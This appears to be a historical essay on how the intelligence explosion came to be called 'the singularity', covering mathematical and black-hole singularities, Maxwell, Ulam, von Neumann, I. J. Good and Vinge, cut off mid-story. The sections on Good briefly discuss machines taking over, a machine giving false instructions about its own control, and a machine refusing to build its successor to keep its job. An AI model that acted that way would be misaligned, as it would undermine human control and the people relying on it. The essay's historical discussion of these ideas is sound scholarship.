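# Why the intelligence explosion came to be called "the singularity", and what unpredictability had to do with it

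## What do "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" each mean?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines that surpass humans at designing machines build successors that are even better at it. Those successors do the same, and machine ability soon far exceeds human ability. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later called much the same prospect "the Singularity" because he thought nothing beyond that point could be known.

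"Intelligence explosion" describes a process, and people can dispute whether better machines really are better designers, how quickly they improve, and when the gains run out. "Singularity" is borrowed from mathematics and physics, where it marks a point at which a function or a theory breaks down. This can happen in several quite different ways, and a good deal depends on which one is meant.

### Infinity at a definite date

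A mathematical singularity is a point at which a function has no value or stops behaving regularly. It need not involve anything infinite. The expression (1 − z)/(1 − z) equals 1 everywhere except at z = 1, where it becomes 0/0. The Cambridge lecture notes *Contour integration* class this among the "rather silly singularities", since it can be removed by setting the missing value to 1. Other singularities come from the way people label things. If a walker heads due north along the Greenwich meridian and crosses the North Pole, their longitude jumps from 0 to 180 degrees, even though the Earth's surface is no different there. The V-shaped graph of the absolute value of x also has a singularity at its corner, where it has no single slope.

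When people talk about a singularity in technology, they usually have in mind the mathematical kind in which a quantity grows without limit as a definite date approaches. This is usually called a finite-time blow-up. An example is the function f(t) = 1/(100 − t), where t is in years. Its value is 0.1 at t = 90, 1 at t = 99, and 10 at t = 99.9. At t = 100 the formula divides by zero, so the function has no value.

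Exponential growth never does this, although people conflate the two in everyday speech. The table compares f with a quantity that starts at the same value and doubles every ten years.

| Year t | 1/(100 − t) | Doubling every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 5.12 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.55 |
| 99.9 | 10 | 10.17 |
| 99.99 | 100 | 10.23 |
| 100 | no value | 10.24 |

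The exponential is ahead for almost the whole century, by a factor of about fifty in year 90, and f overtakes it only in about the last five weeks. The exponential doubles every ten years, while f takes fifty years to double the first time, then twenty-five, then twelve and a half. Because these intervals add up to exactly 100 years, f doubles infinitely many times before the date arrives. An exponential grows at a rate proportional to its size, while f grows at a rate equal to the square of its size, so doubling f quadruples its growth rate.

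The exponential, by contrast, has a finite value at every date, even in year 1000, when it is about 10²⁸. It also has no special date, because it doubles every ten years from any starting year.

An intelligence explosion could follow either curve, or neither. If each generation of machines is twice as capable as the last and takes a year to design, ability grows exponentially. If ability still doubles but each generation takes half as long as the one before (a year, six months, three months), infinitely many generations fit into two years, and the calculated ability grows without limit in that time. If instead each gain is only half the size of the previous one, ability levels off.

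Blow-ups also occur in models of ordinary things, such as a bouncing ball. If a ball keeps a quarter of its energy at each bounce, its speed halves each time, and so does the duration of each hop. If the first hop lasts one second, the ball in the model makes infinitely many bounces in two seconds, and its bouncing frequency goes to infinity. A real ball comes to rest after a finite number of bounces, because the idealised description fails once the hops get small enough.

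The infinity in f is also mild by mathematicians' standards. The formula works again as soon as t passes 100. At t = 101 it gives −1, though a negative value is meaningless if f was counting something. The reciprocal, 1/f, has no infinity at all, since it is just 100 − t, a straight line that crosses zero in year 100. Mathematicians call a singularity like this a pole. As *Contour integration* explains, they can add a single "point at infinity" to the number system, and from that viewpoint a pole is hardly a singularity at all. Anyone who knows that t is close to 100 also knows that f is huge, and can use a simple rule to work out how huge.

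### A point with no limit

Some singularities are much worse. The standard example uses complex numbers, which combine an ordinary number with a multiple of i, the square root of −1. Each complex number corresponds to a point on a plane, so there are many directions from which to approach zero.

The function is e^(1/z), where e is about 2.718. The blog post *The Great Picard Theorem* (2014) points out that it behaves in opposite ways on the two sides of zero. As z approaches zero from the positive side, the value grows rapidly, from about 22,000 at z = 0.1 to about 2.7 × 10⁴³ at z = 0.01. From the negative side, the value shrinks towards zero, from about 0.000045 at z = −0.1 to practically nothing at z = −0.01. Along the multiples of i, its size stays at exactly 1 while its direction on the plane rotates faster and faster.

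So e^(1/z) has no single limit at zero, finite or infinite, and mathematicians call such a point an essential singularity. According to a theorem of the French mathematician Émile Picard, as stated in Weisstein's *Picard's Great Theorem*, an analytic function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception, in any neighbourhood of an essential singularity. An analytic function is, roughly, one smooth enough to write as a power series, and a neighbourhood is a disc around the point, as small as one likes. For e^(1/z) the exception is zero, which it never reaches.

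This is easy to check for e^(1/z). Because the exponential of a complex number repeats every 2πi, the function equals 5 at every point z = 1/(1.609 + 2πik), where 1.609 is the natural logarithm of 5 and k is any whole number. The point is 0.62 from the origin when k = 0, about 0.15 away when k = 1, and about 0.00016 away when k = 1000. Any disc around zero, however small, contains infinitely many of these points. The same calculation works for any value other than zero in place of 5.

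*Laurent series* (Campesato, 2020) explains how the singularity of e^(1/z) at z = 0 differs from a pole. Near a singularity, one can write a function as a sum of powers that includes negative ones, such as 1/z and 1/z². The more negative powers the sum needs, the more severe the singularity. A pole needs only finitely many, which is why multiplying f by (100 − t) removes it. The sum for e^(1/z), which begins 1 + 1/z + 1/(2z²) + 1/(6z³), has infinitely many, so multiplying by a power of z, however high, can't cancel them all.

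The function e^(1/z) is still deterministic, so anyone who knows z exactly can compute its value exactly. But if you know only that z is close to zero, the value could be almost anything, and learning that z is even closer to zero doesn't narrow it down.

### Where a theory fails and where a view ends

Physicists use "singularity" mainly in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. A gravitational singularity is usually described, loosely, as a place, such as the centre of a black hole, where the equations stop giving answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) points out that a location requires a well-behaved geometry, and the geometry is what breaks down. Physicists have no fully agreed definition, but the most widely accepted one is that a spacetime is singular if it contains a path that stops short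 and cannot be extended. For a traveller on such a path, spacetime would end after a finite time on her own watch.

Curvature often grows without bound where a path stops short, as it does near the centre of a standard black hole. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no known measure of runaway curvature is either necessary or sufficient for a path to stop short.

In most of science, a singularity in a theory is a sign that the theory has reached its limits. For example, geometrical optics, which treats light as rays, predicts infinite brightness along the curves where rays bunch together, such as the bright line inside a sunlit coffee cup, but the actual brightness is finite. Many physicists interpret the singularities of general relativity the same way and hope that a quantum theory of gravity will remove them, although some recent results count against that hope. Others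 accept singularities as a real feature of the universe.

An event horizon, by contrast, is the boundary around a black hole from beyond which no signal, not even light, can reach an outside observer. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, it would lie about three kilometres from the centre. Nothing at the horizon has to be infinite, or even extreme. For example, a couple of hundred million solar masses of water, at ordinary density, would sit inside its own horizon.

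General relativity fails for every observer at the singularity, but it still works at the horizon, which only cuts off the view from outside. Suppose an astronaut falls in and flashes a light at every tick of her watch. A colleague at a safe distance receives the flashes further and further apart, each redder and fainter than the last, and never receives the one she sends as she crosses the horizon. To him she seems to freeze just outside it, but she notices nothing unusual. No instrument she could carry would detect the crossing, because the horizon's position depends on the whole future of the spacetime around it, including what falls in later.

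The singularity and the horizon also affect prediction in opposite ways. In a chapter of *A Brief History of Time*, which appears online as Literary Hub's *In Which Stephen Hawking Explains Black Holes*, Stephen Hawking wrote that the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down at the singularity. Outside observers would be unaffected, he added, because no signal from the singularity can reach them. The horizon therefore shields them from the unpredictability, but a "naked" singularity would have no horizon around it. The philosopher John Earman imagined one throwing out old socks and television sets showing Nixon's Checkers speech, with nothing in the past to determine what came next. Roger Penrose conjectured in 1969 that nature never produces a naked singularity in realistic conditions. Counterexamples have since weakened his original version, and whether the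 later versions hold is still an open question.

Quantum theory, however, implies that black holes slowly give off particles. Hawking (1976) argued from this that the breakdown at a singularity sets a fundamental limit on predicting the future, comparable to the uncertainty principle, and does not just reflect ignorance of the correct theory. In his account, observers can study only the region outside a "hidden surface", and they know only a few facts about the black hole, such as its mass, angular momentum and charge. They cannot tell which particles will come out, but they can still work out the odds, because every combination that fits the known facts is equally likely.

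### Three ideas in one word

Applied to human history, "singularity" could mean that some quantity, such as the speed of computers or the size of the economy, will become infinite at a finite date. Measurements of growth are direct evidence for or against this claim. An exponential trend, however steep, does not qualify, because it stays finite at every finite date.

Or the person could mean that a model stops working, in that the methods people use to forecast technology or politics give no sensible answer past a certain point. This would be a limit of those methods, and a better method might still give a sensible answer, as the wave theory of light does for the bright line in the coffee cup.

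"Singularity" can also mean that an observer cannot see past a boundary. Such a claim is incomplete unless it specifies who is looking and from where, since people who cross the boundary may find nothing strange about it. It also needs to specify what the boundary hides. For example, a black hole's horizon hides nearly everything about the matter that fell in, but outside observers can still measure the hole's mass and spin.

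Evidence for one of these ideas is not evidence for the others. The function 1/(100 − t) becomes infinite at year 100, but its behaviour near that year is completely known. The graph of the absolute value has no slope at its corner, although every number involved is finite. At the horizon of a very large black hole, nothing is infinite and the theory holds, but the colleague outside still never receives the astronaut's last flash.

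## Who first spoke of a singularity in human affairs?

In 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote about "singular points" in human life, moments when a tiny cause has a large effect. He thought every life contained some. The earliest known mention of one singularity in the future of all humanity is in Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. Neither Maxwell nor Ulam was describing a takeover by intelligent machines.

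### Small causes with large effects

Maxwell presented his essay to the Eranus Club in Cambridge on 11 February 1873. He asked whether the progress of physics supported determinism, the doctrine that earlier conditions fix everything that happens, including human choices.

Maxwell argued in *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will* that people make predictions by assuming that similar causes have similar effects. The principle that the same causes always have the same effects is of little use to them, because exactly the same circumstances never occur twice. Similar causes do have similar effects in stable systems such as the planets, where a small error in the data leads to a small error in the forecast. In an unstable system, an infinitely small difference now can make a sizeable difference later, so prediction is impossible for anyone whose knowledge of the present is only approximate.

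One of Maxwell's examples was light inside certain crystals. If the direction of a ray changes slightly, the direction in which it leaves usually changes slightly too. But near two special directions, a slight change makes a great difference. Maxwell called this a singularity and expected more complicated phenomena to have many more. His other examples included a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that starts a forest fire, and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". In each case a trigger releases stored energy, and the size of the trigger bears no fixed relation to the amount of energy released. He wrote that "every existence above a certain rank has its singular points", and he thought that higher beings had more of them.

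Maxwell thought human conduct could often be predicted, because singular points are isolated and take up no appreciable part of a life. Statistics work for crowds, much as they do for gas molecules, and a person of settled character will usually act in character. Knowing how to avoid a singular point can also be enough. Chemists could not predict when the explosive gun-cotton would go off by itself, but Maxwell noted that they mainly wanted to find a kind that never had under given conditions.

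Maxwell's account of instability anticipates modern chaos theory, as *James Clerk Maxwell, essay on Determinism and Free Will* points out. It concerns observers with imperfect data and leaves open whether the future is fixed. In an 1879 letter to the scientist Francis Galton, Maxwell described recent French work that went further, showing that some equations of motion allow more than one future from exactly the same present. Suppose a quantity starts at zero and always grows at twice its own square root. The equation allows it to stay at zero for ever, or to stay there for any length of time and then grow as the square of the time since it left. In Maxwell's words, a system in this position may depart "at its own sweet will", without using any force or energy, so even an observer with perfect knowledge of the present could not predict when it would do so.

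### A conversation about technology

Von Neumann, who made major contributions to game theory, computer design and the atomic bomb, died on 8 February 1957. Ulam had been his friend for some 25 years and had worked with him at the Los Alamos laboratory. He wrote the obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), for the American Mathematical Society's *Bulletin*, so he could expect his readers to know mathematical terms.

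The word "singularity" comes at the end of a paragraph about what people value. Von Neumann knew that mathematicians judge their work partly by its beauty, and he once worried that civilisation might come to care less about abstract science. Ulam quotes him as saying that "the interests of humanity may change, the present curiosities in science may cease", and that quite different things might then occupy people's minds.

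Ulam then recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. He writes that this "gives the appearance" of leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, he adds, human affairs "as we know them" could not continue. Ulam doesn't date the conversation or the singularity, or explain what would bring the singularity about, and his next paragraph is about von Neumann's sense of humour. Given the remark just before this passage, Ulam may have been thinking of a change in what people care about as much as a change in their tools.

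A post on the physics blog Backreaction (2014) points out that a reader could easily mistake "essential" for a filler word, but "essential singularity" is a technical term for a point where a function has no limit, finite or infinite, as with e^(1/z) at zero. Mathematicians reading the *Bulletin* would have recognised the term, but it isn't clear that Ulam meant it strictly. Accelerating growth on its own suggests a milder kind of singularity, a pole. The strict meaning is also possible, because an essential singularity can look much like a pole from one side, as e^(1/z) does from the positive side of zero.

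### Forecasting by analytic continuation

On the next page Ulam uses another term from the same branch of mathematics. He thought history was von Neumann's main interest after science, and that von Neumann's detailed knowledge of it shaped his view of the future "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation."

Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is first known. For example, the infinite sum 1 + z + z² + z³ + … equals 1/(1 − z) for every z between −1 and 1, so at z = 1/2 it adds up to 2. At z = −2 the sum has no value, because its running total swings between ever larger positive and negative numbers. But 1/(1 − z) equals 1/3 there, so the formula extends the function beyond where the sum works. No other analytic function can do this, because two analytic functions that agree on even a short stretch must agree everywhere that one can reach by extending them along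 the same route. A perfect record of a short stretch therefore determines the rest, so comparing forecasts based on the past to analytic continuation makes them seem more reliable than they are.

A mathematician who doesn't have the formula can still extend the function in steps. A sum of this type works inside a disc around its centre that extends to the nearest singularity. The sum above has its centre at 0 and the singularity is at 1, so the disc has a radius of 1. The next step is to choose a new centre inside the disc and work out a new sum there. A centre at −1/2 gives a disc of radius 1.5, but a centre at 1/2 gives a radius of only 1/2, and a centre at 0.9 gives 0.1. The discs shrink as the centres move straight towards the singularity, so no number of steps in that direction gets past it.

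Because complex numbers fill a plane, a mathematician can go around the singularity and return to the line on the far side, where the function is again well defined. A historian can't do this, because dates lie on a single line. If history had a singularity, a forecaster using von Neumann's method could predict events close to it but not beyond it.

Ulam's text is consistent with this interpretation, but he never states it. His two remarks are about a page apart, and he doesn't connect them. He explains von Neumann's failed forecasts differently, suggesting that von Neumann took too rational a view of the causes of events, possibly because of his work on game theory. Von Neumann had mostly guessed right about the Second World War and the events leading up to it, but afterwards he thought another calamity was very likely to follow almost at once, and it didn't.

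### Whose word was it?

People often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own. A *Forbes* article presented it as his and dated it to 1958, as Smith noted in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, but von Neumann died in 1957. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* dates the conversation itself to 1958.

Ulam put quotation marks around the remark about the interests of humanity, but not around the sentence about the singularity. He says what the conversation was about, but not who introduced the word. He also switches to the present tense ("gives the appearance"), so the comparison might be his own comment, added as he wrote.

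The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann was a professor, has a typescript of the obituary, Ulam (1957), along with two letters. On 30 December 1957 Ulam sent the draft to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led Los Alamos during the war. He said he had written it in haste to meet a deadline, and asked what he should leave out or add. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January that he would not change a word. The draft already contains the sentence about the singularity, worded as it is in print, so no editor added it later and Oppenheimer did not suggest it.

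Ulam did revise the surrounding text. In the draft, von Neumann forecast events by "analytic prolongation", which Ulam changed to "continuation" for publication. The mathematical idea was the same in both versions. The draft had no echo between this term and the human affairs that "could not continue", so the echo in the published version may not have been deliberate.

Some evidence suggests that the metaphor was von Neumann's. Ulam recalls that von Neumann liked to comment on history and society "with a mathematician's formulation". In *Ulam and Rota discuss von Neumann*, a conversation with the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, Ulam also remembers his witty remarks and comical comparisons. But Ulam used mathematical metaphors too, and described his friend with the phrase "analytic continuation". He also writes of "the history of the race" elsewhere in the obituary, when he summarises von Neumann's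 views on nuclear energy, whereas von Neumann wrote of "the human species" in a 1955 essay on technology. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that at least some of the wording is Ulam's. It seems safest to say that the two men discussed the idea and that Ulam wrote the sentence.

### What von Neumann thought about acceleration

*Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) is the best guide to what von Neumann himself believed. The essay appeared in *Fortune*, which had asked prominent Americans to imagine the country in 1980, as The Free Press recounts. Most of the contributors were optimistic. Von Neumann agreed that technology was still accelerating, but he thought it was leading to a crisis.

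He argued that industrial societies were running out of room. Human reaction times and habits largely determine how long things take, so faster technology had mainly meant doing larger things in the same time, over more of the Earth, rather than doing the same things in less time. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, these societies could absorb the resulting tensions by expanding into new territory and forming larger political units. By the time he wrote, nuclear weapons had made even the largest countries insecure, and he expected control of the climate to entangle nations even more. He thought that by 1980 the crisis would probably go far beyond anything seen before, and that "nobody can say" how it would end.

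The trouble in this argument comes from growth meeting a fixed limit, the size of the planet. Nothing becomes infinite, and the word "singularity" does not appear in the essay. Von Neumann's figures for computers also show only exponential growth, which never becomes infinite in a finite time. In the short text *Defense in Atomic War*, he estimated that computers' overall capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, or grown about a thousandfold in ten years.

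Von Neumann listed automation alongside nuclear energy, better communications and climate control, and didn't single out computers as the cause of the crisis. He described machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes that carried out millions of planned operations a second, and expected people to use them to run factories and to plan. He didn't suggest that such machines would outthink people or design their own successors. Nuclear energy may have dominated his thinking about social change, since Ulam reports that he strongly believed it would change society more than any earlier technological discovery.

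Von Neumann spent much of his last decade working on computers, and Ulam's obituary of him has a separate part on his theory of automata, which drew on electrical engineering and the study of the nervous system. But Ulam doesn't connect that work with the singularity, and his sentence about the singularity doesn't mention machine intelligence. Vinge later remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress.

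Von Neumann did write about the limits of prediction, though. In the 1955 essay, he argued that experience showed that the social and political effects of new technology are "not a priori predictable" and that most early guesses about them are wrong. But he meant technological change in general, including changes much smaller than those he expected next. He thought people had never been able to foresee such effects, so unpredictability could not be what would set a future singularity apart. He was more confident about physical effects, and thought scientists would soon know enough to predict the results of altering the climate. He was also fairly hopeful about survival, because humanity had come through similar tests before.

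Later writers have also found unpredictability in Ulam's sentence. *The doomsday calculation* (Poundstone, 2019) takes its original meaning to be an event that nobody could predict from anything that came before. *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2025) attributes to von Neumann a "working definition" in which progress becomes incomprehensible, but gives no source.

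Ulam claims that human affairs "as we know them" could not continue. He is describing a discontinuity, which can be predictable. If a government floods a valley for a reservoir, village life there can't continue as the residents know it, yet they may know in advance the date of the flooding and the addresses of their new homes. An event can also be unpredictable without causing a discontinuity. Nobody can tell when Maxwell's loosened rock will fall, but life in the valley below may go on much as before.

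## What did I. J. Good argue in 1965, and what did he call it?

I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human would also be better than humans at designing machines, and that this would start a process that left human intelligence far behind. He called this process an "intelligence explosion" and did not use the word "singularity" in his paper. He wrote that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", but he also estimated how likely it was and what the machine would be worth, and discussed how people might build it.

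Good was a British mathematician and statistician, born in London in 1916. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he spent much of the Second World War as chief statistician to Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the code-breaking centre. The two men played chess and talked about intelligent machines. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep it subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, Turing thought they should feel greatly humbled as a species. Good went on to ask what would happen once the machines designed other machines.

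His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Most of it is a theory of how groups of nerve cells store meanings, which he hoped would help engineers build an artificial brain. The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph near the beginning.

### The argument in steps

Good's paragraph contains four steps:

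1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument is conditional because it assumes that someone has already built the machine. He defended that possibility separately in a *New Scientist* article the same year, arguing that human intelligence has limits and that people could eventually build a machine to match or exceed it (described in Toon, 2016, *Can machines become more intelligent than man?*). His definition is also stricter than the argument requires, because a machine that was bad at poetry and diplomacy could still start the process if it was better than people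 at designing machines.

Good doesn't specify what the new machines would be better than. His definition implies that they could be better than anything people could design. If the first ultraintelligent machine is about the best people can design, it could also design machines better than itself, and the process can begin. But the definition doesn't determine how much better the second machine would be, or how hard it would be to design a third.

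By definition, the first ultraintelligent machine would far surpass human intelligence as soon as it was running. For an explosion, improvement must also continue rapidly. This depends on Good's unstated premise that each gain makes the next one possible with comparable effort.

Suppose, for example, that the first redesign takes a year, and that each new machine is twice as good a designer as the last, so it needs half as long for a task of the same difficulty. The table shows how long later redesigns take if each is as hard as the one before, twice as hard, or three times as hard.

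| Difficulty compared with the previous redesign | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 17 hours |
| Twice as hard | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three times as hard | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 38 years |

In every row each machine designs a better one, as Good's third step requires. But in the bottom row progress becomes very slow, and few people would call that an explosion. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who opens a long study of the subject with Good's paragraph, treats the explosion as a question about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", which means using intelligence to produce more intelligence. He calls its economics an open problem.

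### Why "explosion"?

Good attached three references to the phrase "intelligence explosion", all to his own earlier pieces. The oldest is a review, in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* (Good, 1951), of the physicist Douglas Hartree's lectures on calculating machines. Good suggested there that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to their superior once it could do its own programming, but he did not yet describe a runaway increase in intelligence.

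Good had described the runaway in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which IBM printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Perceptrons were simple artificial neural networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed to recognise shapes. On the last page, Good imagined a machine that cost perhaps $100 million and could design a better one. At that point, he said, an "explosion" would clearly occur, and people could hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines.

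He also thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to "the critical size". Good didn't explain the phrase, but physicists use it for nuclear chain reactions. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a small lump of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. In a lump above the critical size, each round of splitting causes a larger one. If every 100 splittings cause 90 more, a reaction that starts with 100 has almost stopped after 100 rounds. If they cause 110 more, the hundredth round has about 1.4 million. Good made a nuclear comparison in the 1965 paper, where he refers to the control of activity in the brain as control of a "cerebral atomic reactor".

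A chain reaction feeds itself, as Good's machines would, and starts abruptly once it passes a threshold. It grows roughly exponentially, in a way physicists can calculate, and stops when the fuel runs out or blows apart. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Progress could meet that definition without becoming unpredictable or making any quantity infinite.

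The comparison led him to expect very little warning. If machines are of little use below the critical size, there will be only a short time between having no very good machines and having a great many superb ones. He favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

### Would each step be affordable?

Good never defended the hidden premise directly, but he made several guesses about costs that bear on it. In 1962 he supposed that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but that spending a small percentage beyond that would produce a "baby Newton". People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

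Good used a similar argument in 1965 against the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only human intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

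These guesses are about how cheaply people could get from human-level machines to the first ultraintelligent one, and they don't cover the cost of later improvements. A more relevant remark in the 1965 paper is Good's suggestion that a well-designed machine with a billion components might do as well as a carelessly designed one with ten thousand billion. If so, good design can reduce the hardware needed by a factor of ten thousand, and a better designer could make large gains without a larger budget. Such savings would shrink, though, as designs approached the best possible.

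Good considered ways the process could fail. In a note to the 1962 essay, he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would have insuperable problems of organisation, as companies and countries can, which might explain why people are not much more intelligent. He preferred explanations that would not apply to machines, such as the risk that a human with a larger head would be top-heavy. If machine intelligence did have a ceiling, he expected machines to be "merely fantastically useful" for tasks such as retrieving information, and an explosion in science would have to come mainly from specially bred human geniuses. But he thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling.

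An editor of the volume added a more cautious note to Good's essay, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. His example was psychical research, but the point would matter most if designing better minds were one of those problems.

Good also discussed a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could improve itself instead by acquiring new equipment. This answers the worry about motive, but each addition would still have to be worth the resources it took.

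### Odds and prices

In the 1958 lecture, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or from about 1972 to the end of 1988. The guess assumed that one would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. Nobody did, but he claimed only better than even odds, so a single failure is weak evidence against his forecast.

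Good predicted the machine's design more accurately. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large artificial neural network, with millions of units working in parallel, that would learn from reward and punishment much as a child does. Barrat thinks Good was more right about neural networks than he knew. Good also suggested connecting the artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters and receivers, but that idea has not caught on.

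Good also estimated the machine's value in money. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and used that amount as a unit, the "keynes". He thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes" (£100 million) to build it. On these figures, if the machine was sure to be beneficial, spending that much would be worthwhile even with a one in a billion chance of success.

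However, Good added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might instead become redundant. Suppose that a successful machine would be worth either plus or minus one megakeynes. A 60 per cent chance of the good outcome gives success an expected value of plus 0.2 megakeynes, and a 40 per cent chance gives minus 0.2. Both amounts are, in magnitude, 200 million times the cost of the project, so the decision depends almost entirely on which outcome is more likely, and Good gave no figure for that.

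### Keeping the machine under control

In his best-known sentence, Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Barrat points out that people often leave out the rest of the sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Docility affects whether people could safely stop inventing, but the explosion would follow either way.

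Under Good's proviso, people depend on the machine to tell them how to control it, but a machine that wasn't already cooperating could give false instructions. In the 1958 lecture, he had said that the result could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings, but he didn't explain how.

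In 1962 Good was mainly worried about conflict between machines, and proposed that there eventually be just one, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built a machine, he expected the two to meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to join together. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he called for an association to deal with the dangers.

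The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat found that Good had changed his mind by 1998. In a biographical note for an award, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### What Good thought nobody could foresee

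Twice in the 1965 paper, Good comes close to saying that the future is unknowable. In the introduction, he says that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In the conclusions, he writes that the explosion will transform society "in an unimaginable way". He doesn't argue for this, and his next sentence is about the need for the first machine to work in parallel.

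The question about principles concerns only the engineering of later machines. Good was ready to describe the first one in detail, because people would design it and probably model it on themselves. The remark about society is broader, but he can't have meant it quite literally, since he had already imagined many changes. In 1962 he predicted that medicine would make "giant strides every month", that eliminating disease would lead to overpopulation, and that efficient robots would cause unemployment. In 1965 he added that people would fear and respect the machines, and perhaps even love them.

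Good had worked on the mathematics of forecasting that something new will happen without knowing what it will be like. In 1953 he published a method, based on an idea of Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and ten of them are the only examples of their species in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 10 per cent, though the method can't predict what that species will look like.

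Good had no sample of ultraintelligent machines to draw on, and he described his conclusions as primarily his own opinions. But he didn't think the machines' novelty ruled out estimates. His 1965 paper discusses at some length the probabilities of events that have never occurred. He considered these probabilities relevant to intelligence itself, which people sometimes define as the ability to adapt to new circumstances.

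He also expected thinking machines to be unpredictable long before they were ultraintelligent. In the 1951 review, he described a machine that thinks for itself as one that handles symbols in a "non-predictable but useful manner", and suggested that storing random numbers in it could help. In a note to the 1962 essay, he said people would tend to credit a machine with judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. Good saw unpredictability as an ordinary feature of thought, and thought people could still expect the results to be useful.

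### How Good's argument got its later name

The word "singularity" appears neither in Good's 1965 paper nor in the three earlier pieces he cites for the explosion. Others later applied the label to his argument, and some now credit him with the later idea as well. For example, an entry on the website History of Information is headlined *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, though its text more carefully describes the concept as one "later known as" the technological singularity.

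Good foresaw superhuman machines and a runaway in their design, but he didn't claim that this would put the future beyond human knowledge. Barrat says that Good never used the word "singularity", but counts his argument as the first of three definitions of it. Vinge treated the runaway and the unknowable future as separate ideas. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he credits Good with "the essence of the runaway" but says Good didn't follow it to its most disturbing consequences.

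## How did a problem in writing fiction lead Vinge to the word?

Vernor Vinge came to the idea by trying to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent person. The magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody could write such a story. Vinge later decided that the same difficulty affected any realistic story set after the creation of superhuman intelligence, and that it applied to the real future as well. By his own account, he first called this point in history a singularity in 1982. He first did so in print in January 1983.

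### A chimpanzee and a computer

In 1962, during his last year of high school, Vinge set out to write about the first man whose mind was linked directly to a computer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls describing the plot to his younger sister, who found it dull except for the part about a chimpanzee. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story first and saved the man's, which he considered the important one, for later. Campbell bought the chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!", for his magazine *Analog*, which published it in 1966.

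The hero, Norman Simmons, is a chimpanzee whose brain works with a powerful remote computer. Through a link that somebody should have cut, he absorbs everything in the US government's files and escapes from an underground base. In under six hours he eludes a large armed force and deduces that the Soviets have a spy network the Americans had missed. Soldiers catch him only because he strays too far from his computer and his mind breaks down.

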